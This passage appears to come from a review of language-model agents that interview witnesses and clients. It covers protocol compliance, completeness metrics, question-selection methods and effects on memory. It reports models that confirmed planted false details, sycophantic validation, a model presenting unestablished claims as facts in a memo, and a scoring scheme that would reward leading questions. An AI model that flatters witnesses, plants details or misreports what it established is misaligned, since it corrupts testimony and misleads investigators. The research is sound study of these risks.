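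A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), did examine rapport. It describes two experiments, again with children who had witnessed a staged event. In one, either a language model or a human wrote the questions for the rapport phase, and all the children then got the same standard questions about the event. Children who got the model's questions said more, gave more detailed answers and later recalled the event more accurately, though the children liked both interviewers equally. In the other experiment, the rapport phase was the same for everyone, and either the model or a trained human wrote the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions and used fewer of the recommended open prompts. It drew more correct details per question, but the children it questioned made more errors about central aspects of the event.

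Whether a human or an avatar presented the questions made no significant difference. HEUNI's summary, *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), recommends that such tools complement trained interviewers. One of the researchers works at HEUNI, a crime prevention institute.

Together with the avatar results, this suggests that how closely a model follows the procedure depends on the phase of the interview. Building rapport mostly means showing interest in whatever the child brings up, but GPT-4 went wrong by doing the same when it had to ask about abuse. The errors about central details are worrying because in a real case those details would include things like who hit whom. Whether such errors stay in a child's memory is a separate question.

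### Fidelity in a courtroom

In court, the permitted form of a question depends on who asks it, so an agent that asks questions there must keep to its role as well as follow the order of the trial.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimCourt, a simulation in which language models play everyone in a Chinese criminal trial, including the defendant. The trial has five fixed stages: preparation, investigation, evidence, debate and final statement. In preparation, for example, the judge has to check identities, advise the defendant of their rights and ask whether anyone objects to the judge or other officials taking part. Each model receives a description of its role and its tasks in the current stage. After every stage, it updates its strategy and summarises what has happened.

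Three legally qualified annotators compared simulated trials with the records of 20 real trials on the same charges and facts, without being told which was which. They preferred the simulated judge overall in 95% of cases and the simulated prosecutor in all of them. The simulated prosecutor did least well on lawful questioning, where the annotators preferred it in 40% of cases, preferred the real prosecutor in 15%, and saw no difference in 45%.

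In one case, the real judge had the defendant shown their signed statement of guilt and asked whether they had signed it. The simulated judge asked whether the defendant had signed voluntarily but skipped the required step of showing them the document. The real prosecutor asked whether the defendant's earlier statements were true. The simulated prosecutor asked whether the defendant had let three people use drugs in the bedroom on a particular night, a leading question that contained the accusation itself and broke a rule on the form of questions. The stages were still in the right order.

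The high preference rates warrant some caution because annotators read transcripts, where a model's full sentences and long legal citations may look better than the clipped speech of a busy courtroom. The difference in style may also have revealed which record was real. Preferences also do not measure compliance, since a draw can mean that both prosecutors asked lawful questions or that neither did.

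### How small failures add up

Suppose that a procedure has twelve required steps and that an agent carries out each one 99% of the time. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance that an interview contains all twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

About 89% of the interviews include every required step. If the agent carried out each step 95% of the time, only 54% of interviews would be complete. For 99% to be complete, it would have to carry out each step about 99.92% of the time.

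An agent can also break the procedure by asking badly formed questions. If each of an interview's 25 questions has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the interview has a 78% chance of containing no bad question. The chance that it has neither a bad question nor a missing step is 69%.

In practice the failures are probably not independent. A bad phone line, or a summary that drops part of the instructions, can make several steps fail in the same interview. Such clustering raises the share of compliant interviews. If all twelve steps always fail together, 99% of interviews are compliant and 1% contain none of the steps. If two failures never occur in the same interview, 88% are compliant. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the highest possible number of defective interviews, but it understates how bad some of them may be.

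An average compliance rate can also hide which witnesses get the non-compliant interviews. An agent might never miss a step with 95% of witnesses but carry out each step only 80% of the time with the remaining 5%, perhaps because they pause for a long time or speak a dialect. Its average would still be 99% per step, and about 95% of all interviews would be fully compliant, but a witness in the small group would have only a 7% chance of a compliant interview. Individual officers have weaknesses too, but a fault in a model can affect more witnesses because it can recur in every interview of the same kind, wherever police use the model.

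Real measurements show the same compounding. Xu and colleagues gave 14 models conversational tasks with an average of 6.8 requirements, such as keeping to a certain role or scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements but completed an average of only about 64% of the tasks without a miss, with a range of 53.0% to 76.5% across models. Raising 90.6% to the power of 6.8 gives only 51%. Failures clustering in the same tasks may explain part of the difference, but some of it arises because the tasks varied in length and the models in ability.

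### Keeping to the rules over a long interview

An agent that follows its instructions at the start of an interview may stop following them half an hour later. The longest interview in the experiment by Sun and colleagues had 60 questions about a video of at most ninety seconds, so an interview about a real crime can become very long.

Recent models follow instructions fairly consistently in short conversations. Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten turns, and the models followed early instructions as reliably as late ones. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models at up to twelve turns. They gave each model a standing rule, asked questions that pushed it toward breaking the rule, and then checked whether the next answer both kept the rule and did what the user had asked. Success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for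 DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the average barely fell as conversations got longer.

In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked. An agent that recites the interview protocol perfectly in a demonstration for buyers may therefore still break it with a witness. Conditional rules, such as those about when an option-posing question is allowed, had the lowest average success rate of the five rule types tested, at 88.6%, although the differences were modest. The test had only 125 items per model.

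*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them freely downloadable and many of them small, in longer conversations of 50 turns. Between the first and last turn, compliance with a single rule fell by 26% on average. With three rules given at the start it fell by 38%, and with rules added along the way it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, still lost up to 12% with one rule and 40% when the rules accumulated. An interview is close to the accumulating case, because each phase adds rules and each answer changes which questions are permitted.

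The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But none of these tests involved interviewing a witness, so they can only suggest which failures to look for.

### Scripts, free models and coded sequences

A developer who wants the agent to follow the procedure more closely can leave fewer decisions to the model. At the extreme, the agent follows a fixed script, asking everyone the same questions in the same order. Psychologists already have a similar tool for witnesses, the Self-Administered Interview, which people complete without an interviewer. A fixed script guarantees the required steps and their order, and experts can check the wording of every question in advance. But an agent following one can't ask the bystander outside the pub to say more about the shoving unless the script's author anticipated it. Younger children may also lack the language skills to complete a form like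 the Self-Administered Interview, as Sun and colleagues note.

An unconstrained model, by contrast, can follow up anything the witness says, in the witness's own words, as the protocols recommend. But the interview's steps, order and form depend on the model following its prompt, and the penguin example shows what can happen when it doesn't.

The compromise is a coded sequence, in which ordinary software tracks the phase and decides when the next one begins, while the model writes the questions within each phase. The software can deliver fixed passages, such as the ground rules, word for word, and can give the model only the few rules that apply at the moment instead of the whole protocol. The long-conversation tests suggest that this should help. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, compliance returned to its initial level, although it then fell faster than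 before. Zhu and Yuan recovered up to 24.4 percentage points by restating the rule in a structured reminder.

The software can't easily decide whether a phase has achieved its purpose. It can require three open prompts before any specific question, but one witness may have told everything after the first prompt and another may only be getting started after the third. In an agent, the model has to make that judgment. An agent can also ask the wrong questions in the right phase, as SimCourt's prosecutor did.

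No published experiment seems to compare all three designs on the same witnesses, but the earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much a coded sequence could help. If software handles ten of the twelve steps and never fails, the model handles only two, and 98% of interviews contain every step. The model is still as likely to get each of the 25 questions wrong, so 22% of interviews still contain a bad question. A checker that catches nine out of ten bad questions before the witness hears them would reduce that to about 2.5%. This estimate is too optimistic if the same model writes and checks the questions.

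## Whether the agent asks about everything that matters

An agent that follows the procedure may still fall short on completeness, the other standard for questioning. The simplest measure of completeness is a ratio:

completeness = matters covered ÷ matters required

A matter counts as covered even if the recorded answer is "I don't know", because no interviewer can get a fact from a witness who never knew it.

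### How an interview can be 90% complete and still fail

Suppose a student reports that her housemate took her laptop from their kitchen. In England and Wales, theft means dishonestly appropriating property belonging to someone else, intending to permanently deprive them of it. An agent questioning the student might work from a list of ten matters to ask about.

| Matter | Essential to the charge | Covered |
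|---|---|---|
| What the housemate took | Yes | Yes |
| Whom it belonged to | Yes | Yes |
| How she knows it was him | Yes | Yes |
| What he did with it | Yes | Yes |
| Whether he had reason to think she agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Whether he meant to keep it for good | Yes | No |
| When it happened | No | Yes |
| Where it happened | No | Yes |
| What the laptop was worth | No | Yes |
| Who else saw or heard anything | No | Yes |

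The agent covered nine of the ten, so the interview is 90% complete, but it never asked whether the student had heard the housemate say he was going to sell the laptop. She can't know what he was thinking, but she may have heard him say that. Borrowing something without permission is not normally theft, so the charge fails unless other evidence shows that he meant to keep the laptop.

One remedy is to give important matters more weight:

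weighted completeness = sum of (weight × coverage) ÷ sum of weights

Coverage is 1 if the interview establishes a matter, 0 if the matter is missing, and something in between if the answer is partial. If each essential matter has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the interview scores 19 out of 22, or 86%. Raising the weight of intent alone to 10 lowers the score to 66%. Any such average lets the time, the place and the value of the laptop partly make up for the missing intent, which the law does not allow.

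A stricter rule counts the interview as complete only if the agent has covered every essential matter, and scores the other matters separately. The result would then read "incomplete: intent missing; other matters 4 of 4". This is more useful to a detective, who can phone the student and ask about what is missing. Someone still has to choose the essential matters, which change with the case. If the housemate admits taking the laptop but says he was borrowing it, his identity hardly matters any more and nearly everything depends on his intent.

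### Drawing up the list and ticking it off

To track coverage, an agent needs a list of topics for the offence, a way to mark which topics the answers have covered, a way to choose the next question and a rule for when to stop.

Lawyers can write the list in advance, or a language model can derive it from the offence. Calder and colleagues say that within five years police could use language models, among other tasks, to generate questions for a specific offence and to identify which points to prove are missing from a statement. They warn that generated questions may not reflect recent legal decisions or guidance.

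A generated list also depends on how the developer words the prompt. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a questioning system that begins by listing what it doesn't know. In one test, a model listed five unresolved matters in each of a set of medical cases, using three differently worded prompts. Two lists for the same case typically had about four of the five matters in common. A list written by lawyers would not vary with the prompt, but it may cover the wrong offence. If the housemate pushed the student aside to get the laptop, the allegation may be robbery, and the agent needs to ask about force.

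An agent may mark an item as covered when the answer was too vague to settle it. Suppose it asks whether the housemate said anything about bringing the laptop back, and the student replies, "He might have, he says all sorts." *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026), which describes an agent that interviews people about their work, scores coverage from 0 to 1 because a mention may be brief or superficial. Once that agent marks a topic complete, it replaces its notes on the topic with a summary. If an agent did this in a police interview, the summary could change "he might have" to "he said he would return it", and nothing would prompt the agent to ask again.

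*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model presenting unknowns as facts in this way. In the study, 26 models each played a lawyer interviewing simulated clients, based on 461 Chinese and US court cases, and then wrote a legal memo. One withdrawn client gave short, evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. The model Kimi K2.6 covered 82% of the facts in that case, but its memo treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable, though it had established neither.

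The same test measured separately whether models obtained facts and whether they checked them. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, covered 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up and verification questions that legal experts considered necessary. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 77% and 36%. A likely reason is that clients volunteer many facts, which then reach the memo unchecked. The models did worse with reluctant or deferential clients than with cooperative ones, while clients who challenged the lawyer lowered performance less. This is a concern for police work because a frightened witness may be both reluctant and deferential.

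The gap is even wider in BALAR's medical cases. After 25 questions, the system had asked about 98% of the matters that needed resolving, but it had the correct value for all of them in only 28% of the cases. Both figures are approximate because language models produced the reference answers and did the matching. An agent that measures coverage by the questions it has asked could therefore report near-perfect coverage without having all the facts right.

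### Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

A model may notice that an important item is missing and still ask about it badly. *LexPilot* (2026) tested models on civil law consultations in China. A small model specialised in law was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking useful questions about them.

BALAR calculates which question to ask next. Before the conversation, a language model proposes a list of unknowns, the possible values of each, and candidate questions. It also labels each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely under each value. Ordinary software turns these labels into probabilities, picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most, and updates the probabilities after the reply.

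The method measures uncertainty in bits. In the laptop case, if the agent puts the probability that the housemate meant to keep the laptop rather than return it at 50%, its uncertainty about intent is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. If it puts the probability that the laptop belonged to the student at 95%, its uncertainty about ownership is only 0.29 bits. A question about intent can therefore reduce uncertainty much more than one about ownership, and an agent that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty might never ask whose laptop it was. The prosecution has to prove ownership even when nobody doubts it, so for police work the method would also need a list of compulsory questions.

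BALAR can add items that its checklist left out. Suppose the student mentions in passing that she owed the housemate £300. If he believed that this gave him a legal right to the laptop, he may not have been dishonest, but none of the ten items is about debts. When BALAR's existing questions look unlikely to settle the matter in the remaining turns, it adds a new item and writes questions about it. In the medical cases, disabling this feature reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 68% to 59%.

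Anugraha and colleagues build the unexpected into the agent's objective:

value of the interview = α × coverage of planned topics + γ × coverage of unforeseen topics − β × cost of the questions

The developer sets α, β and γ. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and favours the most valuable one. In tests with simulated interviewees, it covered 4.7% more of the planned topics than the best competing system, in fewer turns. A police force might want a high γ for a first account and a low β for a serious offence, where missing a fact would be much worse than asking a few extra questions.

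The closest test to a criminal investigation used 100 fictional murder cases with up to five suspects each. The system, BALAR, could ask simulated suspects 25 questions before naming the murderer. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, it was right in 47% of the cases. Its reported relative gain of 14.6% over the best earlier method implies that the earlier method was right in about 41%, and with 100 cases, a difference of six points could be due to chance. BALAR's own probabilities pointed to the right suspect in 63% of the cases, but the final answer came from a separate request to the model, which often gave a different answer and so didn't use everything the questioning had brought out. Qwen2.5-32B is an old and fairly small model, and current ones would probably do better. A more important limitation is that the murderer was always one of the listed suspects, which isn't guaranteed in a real investigation.

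The agent in *SparkMe* ends the interview when no topic on its agenda is pending, so the interview can end too soon if a topic is wrongly marked as covered. BALAR stops when one answer becomes probable enough or it runs out of questions. An investigator who stopped asking questions once 90% sure of the culprit would stop just when contrary evidence matters most. Echarghaoui and colleagues found BALAR overconfident on medical cases and underconfident on detective cases, so a threshold that suits one kind of case may be wrong for another.

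### What agents have covered in tests

An agent without a tracker can miss topics even on a short list. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, an interviewer based on GPT-4o that asks people about a chatbot they have just used. It had six topics to cover and averaged about nine exchanges per interview. Human annotators who checked a sample of interviews found that it covered 73.6% of the topics on average. It covered general impressions in 89.9% of the sampled interviews, but whether the chatbot was credible in only 37.3%, so at most 37.3% could have met a requirement to cover all six topics. CLUE's developers gave it the topics in a prompt and left it to keep track of them. Newer models may do this better.

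Unlike those interviewees, the people that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied in *RPS* had reason to hide things. Their benchmark, IELegal, uses 1,000 Chinese criminal cases. A language model extracted the time, place, people and events from each case and labelled each fact as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the defendant. In one case, a man punched a driver over an unpaid referral fee. The punch is unfavourable, while the unpaid fee is favourable because it helps to explain his motive. A second set of 1,000 cases adds plausible details that a language model invented.

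A language model then plays the defendant, and another plays a lawyer who can ask ten questions to find out what happened. The defendant answers truthfully about favourable and neutral facts, but may leave out or partly conceal an unfavourable fact unless the lawyer asks about it directly.

The method, called reinforcement prompt selection (RPS), gives the lawyer four questioning strategies: explore broadly, confirm precise facts, check details against one another, and confront the client about gaps. A small neural network learns by trial and error which strategy to use next. Its reward for each answer is meant to be the fraction by which that answer narrows the gap between the facts gathered so far and the full facts.

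On both sets of cases, RPS finished ahead of every fixed strategy and of a language model that wrote a new strategy before each question. On the original cases, it also beat two automatic methods of improving the lawyer's prompt. A lawyer with no strategy did worst among the fixed approaches. On the more detailed cases, RPS and broad exploration started behind but did better in later rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that asking very specific questions early may limit what the lawyer learns.

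To compute the score, software compares each fact the lawyer extracted with the most similar fact in the case file, then averages how close the pairs are in meaning. The score therefore does not measure completeness. A lawyer who learned only that the incident happened at ten in the evening could score almost perfectly without discovering the punch. *GuideLLM* (2025), which concerns interviews for autobiographies, avoids this by reporting both coverage, the share of the true events that came up in the interview, and precision, the share of the extracted events that are correct. RPS's lead shows that its facts matched the file more closely, but not whether it found more of them.

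The simulated defendant also reveals any secret when asked about it directly. A real suspect can lie or stay silent, so pointed questions work better in the benchmark than they would in a real case.

Questions about documents can also miss things that matter. *Using ChatGPT to Support Criminal Investigations* (Alotaibi and Baber, 2024) compared the questions ChatGPT proposed for a fictional drug-trafficking and money-laundering case with those of eight doctoral students working in pairs. Both sets of questions were about what to look for in phone logs, bank accounts, police statements and harbour records, not what to ask in an interview.

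ChatGPT asked whether there were "any unusual transactions", while the students asked whether any payment exceeded £10,000 and whether any recurred. ChatGPT asked what the van rental and harbour records showed about the suspects, and the students asked whether anyone involved in the crime had rented a van or owned a yacht. ChatGPT's list was broader and included some matters the students did not ask about, such as who had attended a gala dinner and whether the evidence contradicted the official reports.

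Much of this difference may be because ChatGPT saw only a summary of the case, while the students had the whole file. ChatGPT's answers also changed when the researchers listed the types of evidence in a different order. Still, broad questions make a list look more complete than it is. The question "Are there any unusual transactions?" seems to cover every payment in the accounts, but the person searching them has to decide what is unusual.

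### Pressing for a missing answer

An agent with one essential item left has a reason to press for it, and pressing leads towards suggestive questions. It could ask the student, "He was never going to give it back, was he?" If she says yes, completeness rises to 100%, but the answer is worth little because the agent supplied it. Some RPS strategies make such questions more likely. The example questions for confronting a client refer to surveillance footage and meeting notes that contradict the client's account. A model that imitates these questions when the file contains no such evidence would be inventing evidence.

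The usual solution is to ask open questions first and narrow ones late, as interview protocols already require. The agent should also flag answers to narrow questions.

| Question to the student | Type | When the agent may ask it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me everything that happened when he took the laptop." | Open | First |
| "You said he was on the phone. What did you hear him say?" | Directive | After the free account |
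| "Did he say anything about what he would do with the laptop?" | Option-posing | Last, with the answer flagged |
| "He was never going to give it back, was he?" | Suggestive | Never |

The flag lets a prosecutor see that the student mentioned a planned sale only after the agent raised the subject. If the student still doesn't know the answer to a question, the agent should record "asked, not known" and move on, because repeating the question would suggest that her first answer was wrong.

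A developer could instead subtract points for suggestive questions, as the formula in *SparkMe* subtracts a penalty for asking questions. That is risky because if the agent earns three points for obtaining a missing essential item and loses one for a leading question, it gains by leading the witness. A ban avoids this trade-off to the extent that the software can recognise suggestive questions. Anugraha and colleagues mention that developers could add ethical constraints to their objective, but they did not test any.

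### Facts that point away from the suspect

In England and Wales, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. A list based only on the points to prove tends to favour the prosecution. In the laptop case, a fairer list would also include whether the housemate had borrowed it before, whether the student owed him anything, whether he had sent a message about returning it, and who else had access to the kitchen. With these four additions, the interview that covered nine of ten matters covers nine of fourteen, or 64%.

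An agent that hears only one side may also adopt that side's view of the case. In one *DLawBench* consultation about a performance pay dispute, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memo. But it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or policy provided for the bonus. The memo resolved none of the legal issues the experts had listed.

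When a student says her laptop was stolen, the agent may adopt a similar theory, look for details of a theft, and never ask whether she had lent the laptop to anyone before. If her housemate later tells police that he often borrowed it, they will have to question her again, and by then she will know what his defence is.

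## How questions from a machine affect a witness's memory

A suggestive question can change both the answer a witness gives at the time and what they later remember. If an agent suggests to the student that her housemate was never going to return the laptop, she may agree, and a month later she may sincerely remember hearing him say so. An officer who then interviews her with open questions will hear the agent's suggestion as her own recollection. But questioning can also protect a memory, because people tend to retain an event better if they recall it soon afterwards. Experiments with chatbots have produced both effects.

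### How a suggestion becomes a memory

Suppose an agent asks the bystander outside the pub, "Which hand was the bottle in?", when there was no bottle. Because the question is about the hand, the witness may picture the scene with a bottle and answer, "The right, I think." The agent replies that this fits what other people saw, and the witness becomes surer. A week later a detective asks for a free account, and the witness mentions the bottle unprompted, having forgotten where the idea came from.

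Misleading questions can change what a witness remembers, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces it to experiments published in 1974, in which people watched films of car accidents. People asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher estimates than people asked how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, those asked the "smashed" question were also more likely to report broken glass, though the film showed none. The new information may merge with the original memory, or people may retain both and confuse their sources.

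A misleading suggestion distorts memory more after a delay, because people whose memory has faded are less able to notice that the suggestion doesn't fit. Repetition also strengthens the effect, especially when the same false detail arrives in different forms, as it would if an agent mentioned a nonexistent bottle on the phone and again in a written summary. Even people with exceptionally accurate memories of their own lives accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

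Correct suggestions cause a different problem. If the agent took the detail of the bottle from another witness's statement, and there really was a bottle, the bystander's account becomes more accurate but no longer independently supports the other witness's account.

An early interview can protect a witness's memory because recalling an event soon afterwards helps to stabilise the memory of it. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, cite an experiment in which people asked about a simulated incident three weeks later recalled about 43% fewer details than people interviewed immediately. An early account also records what the witness remembered before they talked to other witnesses or read about the case.

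### An experiment with planted falsehoods

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave the first warning about language models in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 adults a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three quarters of the participants then answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained a false detail, before taking a memory test. The rest took the test without being questioned first. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

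One group answered these questions in an online survey and another in a chat with a scripted bot. A third group chatted with GPT-4, which asked the same questions and also commented on each answer. The memory test counted a false memory each time a participant answered a question about one of the five false details on the "yes" side of the scale. Nearly all the participants took the test again a week later.

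| Condition | False memories on the day | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to GPT-4 had an average of 1.82 false memories each, out of a possible five. When tested the same day, they had significantly more than people who used the survey or the scripted bot. The scripted bot and the survey did not differ significantly, which suggests that GPT-4's comments did more harm than the chat format.

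The researchers had designed those comments to mislead. They told GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the planted falsehood, and to tell people who rejected the falsehood that they were wrong. When one participant accepted the suggestion of a car, GPT-4 called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this did not match the records and that few people had noticed the detail, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

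The experiment therefore measures how much a model can amplify a false detail that someone has given it, not how often an agent with honest instructions would introduce one. It also doesn't show that the harm requires a language model. Chan and colleagues didn't test a scripted bot that made similar comments or a police officer who read them aloud, and either might have done as much harm.

After a week, the generative group's rate of false memories had hardly changed, while the control group's had nearly doubled, so the gap shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. A likely reason is that the first memory test had asked everyone, including the control group, about things like the tattoo. If so, even a yes/no question asked without pressure can create a false memory.

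Average confidence in false memories was also about twice as high in the generative group as in the control group (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). However, a false memory scored at least 1, so the control group's average could be below 1 only if people without any false memories counted as 0. Part of the difference must therefore come from more people having false memories, rather than from people being more confident in them.

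*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that included an honest chatbot as well as a misleading one. After 180 people read a news-style article, some discussed it with a chatbot that either kept to the facts or mixed in false claims, others read an honest or misleading summary, and a control group did neither. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones of any group. However, the participants had read about events instead of witnessing them, and they took the memory test straight away.

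### Chatbots that helped people remember

ChatCharlie, a chatbot developed by British psychologists, takes a first account by asking prepared questions and storing the typed replies. It begins with ground rules and uses open invitations and some closed and forced-choice questions. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested it with 90 adults who watched a one-minute video of a non-violent shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave an account to ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and a third gave none. A week later, the same human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

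| First account | Correct details after a week | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.67 | 6.57 | 88.9% |
| Human interviewer | 52.47 | 4.40 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.17 | 5.97 | 85.2% |

People who had given a first account to ChatCharlie recalled nearly 50% more correct details than people who had given no first account. The total number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. When asked specific questions in the interview, however, the ChatCharlie group made more errors than the group that had first spoken to a human.

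The results for confabulations, meaning details that were not in the video at all, are less clear. According to the paper's text, both kinds of first account reduced them, but its table shows the lowest average for no first account (0.73, compared with 0.87 for ChatCharlie and 1.63 for the human interviewer). The published accuracy figures fit the table better than the text, so the claimed reduction is doubtful.

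Dando and Adam planted no false details, so their experiment shows that an early account helped people retain what they saw, but not that it made them resistant to later suggestions. They also mention two possible drawbacks that they did not test. Recalling some details can make related ones harder to recall later, and describing a culprit can sometimes make it harder to pick that person out of a line-up. A police force would want to know whether chatbot interviews affect line-up identification before using them with every witness of a street robbery.

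The chatbot that Minhas and colleagues tested builds its follow-up questions from the witness's own words. It first asks the witness to return mentally to the scene and report everything, two techniques from the cognitive interview. Language software then picks out keywords from the reply and puts them into a template, such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." Because the software only fills in templates, it has much less scope than GPT-4 to invent something.

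The experiment compared it with three other tools, using 127 people who had watched a video of workplace sexual harassment lasting under two minutes.

| Tool | Correct items | Extra descriptive items | Incorrect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Questionnaire with general follow-ups | 16.68 | 1.91 | 2.44 |
| Chatbot with the same general follow-ups | 15.83 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
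| Chatbot with follow-ups in the witness's words | 17.88 | 4.09 | 1.48 |

The personalised follow-ups drew out about twice as many descriptive details as the general ones. The chatbot drew out significantly more correct items than the single open question, but not significantly more than the general follow-ups. This supports asking follow-ups more than it supports personalising them. Participants gave their accounts after a short filler task and took no later memory test, so the experiment shows what they reported, not what they remembered later. The company behind a commercial version of the chatbot funded the work, and one of the three researchers had helped to create that product. The researchers declared both facts and had registered their plan in advance.

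### Writing a statement with GPT

Witnesses may also turn to a general-purpose chatbot on their own, before or after they speak to police. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of an apparent convenience store robbery and, 15 minutes later, wrote a witness statement with the help of GPT-4. Thirteen used the default model. The other fifteen used a version that the researchers had instructed to follow an eyewitness protocol, with open questions based on what the witness had already said.

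An hour later, both groups took a test of 50 factual questions about the video. They scored almost the same, 24.23 with the default model and 24.20 with the guided one. This is weak evidence that the guidance made no difference to accuracy, because with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of three points. The test was also very hard. Someone who guessed yes or no at random would average 25, so many participants must have answered "unsure" or been wrong. Because everyone used GPT-4, the experiment can't show whether the model helped or harmed memory compared with writing alone.

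In the guided group, people who felt they understood the incident more clearly tended to score higher on the test (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the default group, that feeling was not correlated with test scores, but it was correlated with how accurate people thought GPT was (0.66). A detective who relied on how certain a witness seemed would therefore have done better with the guided group. But because that group had only fifteen people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83. In the ChatCharlie experiment, people's confidence did not predict their accuracy.

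The participant interviews reveal more than the scores. People noticed when the default model added sounds to a silent video, but they were much less sure when it got something plausible wrong, such as the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people present. One participant suspected that the draft contained added details but left them in, not knowing how to correct them. Another, in the guided group, first wrote that a person had possibly fallen. After the model asked for details, the participant wrote that "a person wearing black pants fell". The question may have brought back a real memory or led the participant to guess, and the finished statement doesn't show which.

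### Why some systems help and others harm

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments disappears once the systems are compared on three features.

| System | Who supplied the details | Comments on the answers | Rewording of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot in Chan and colleagues | The researchers, who planted five false ones | Confirmed and embellished the false ones | Repeated false details in new words |
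| ChatCharlie | The witness | None reported | None reported |
| Chatbot in Minhas and colleagues | The witness | None reported | Repeated the witness's keywords |
| Default GPT-4 in Zhou and colleagues | The witness, with additions by the model | Varied | Drafted or polished the statement if asked |

Who supplies the content matters most, because a detail has to come from somewhere before anyone can confirm or reword it. The expected harm from an agent depends on how often it introduces a false detail and how readily people then accept it:

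extra false memories = false details introduced × rise in acceptance per detail

If an agent introduced one false detail in every tenth interview, and people reacted as they did to the scripted chatbot on the day of the experiment, 1,000 interviews would produce about 16 extra false memories (100 × 0.16). With comments like GPT-4's, there would be about 26. Both estimates take the rise in acceptance from a single experiment with a single video. There seems to be no measurement of how often a well-instructed agent introduces false details. Järvilehto and colleagues, for example, did not count suggestive questions.

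Feedback affects how firmly a detail becomes fixed in a witness's memory. Chan and colleagues had to instruct their model to confirm falsehoods, but language models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. Milne and May report from ongoing research that sycophantic systems that validate and elaborate on accounts can significantly reduce the accuracy of recall, though they have not yet given figures. An agent can thank witnesses for their time without telling them they are right, but that may not be enough, because people can take even silence as approval. One participant in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues assumed that an answer was right because the assistant had not objected. It would probably help if the agent said at the start that it doesn't know what happened.

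An agent can introduce a detail by paraphrasing, even without asking a question. If the bystander says, "He might have had something in his hand," and the agent sums this up as "So he was holding an object," the summary removes the bystander's doubt. Repeating the witness's exact words is safer if the speech recognition software transcribed them correctly.

Written summaries carry the same risk. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report significantly impaired people's memory of the incident. Actively looking for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely prevented this. An agent that reads an account back should therefore ask the witness to look for mistakes,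 not just whether the account is correct. Footage is less suitable for witnesses, because after watching it they are no longer reporting only what they remember.

### Witnesses missing from the experiments

The people in these experiments had only watched a short video or read a text, and they had nothing at stake. Real witnesses may have been terrified, and the findings on stress and misinformation are mixed. Loftus and colleagues describe military personnel who could be misled about a harsh half-hour interrogation they had undergone in training. In another experiment, stress after the event reduced the effect of misinformation. Someone typing to a chatbot may also become distressed without anyone noticing. For this reason Adam (2025), in *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information*, the thesis behind ChatCharlie, warns that typed interviews may be unsuitable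 after traumatic events and for vulnerable witnesses.

Many witnesses outside a pub will have been drinking. In one experiment that Loftus and colleagues review, people who were drunk when they saw a staged theft were more likely to accept suggestions a week later, when sober. A chatbot interview on the same night would shorten the delay, but the witness would be answering while drunk, which none of the chatbot experiments tested.

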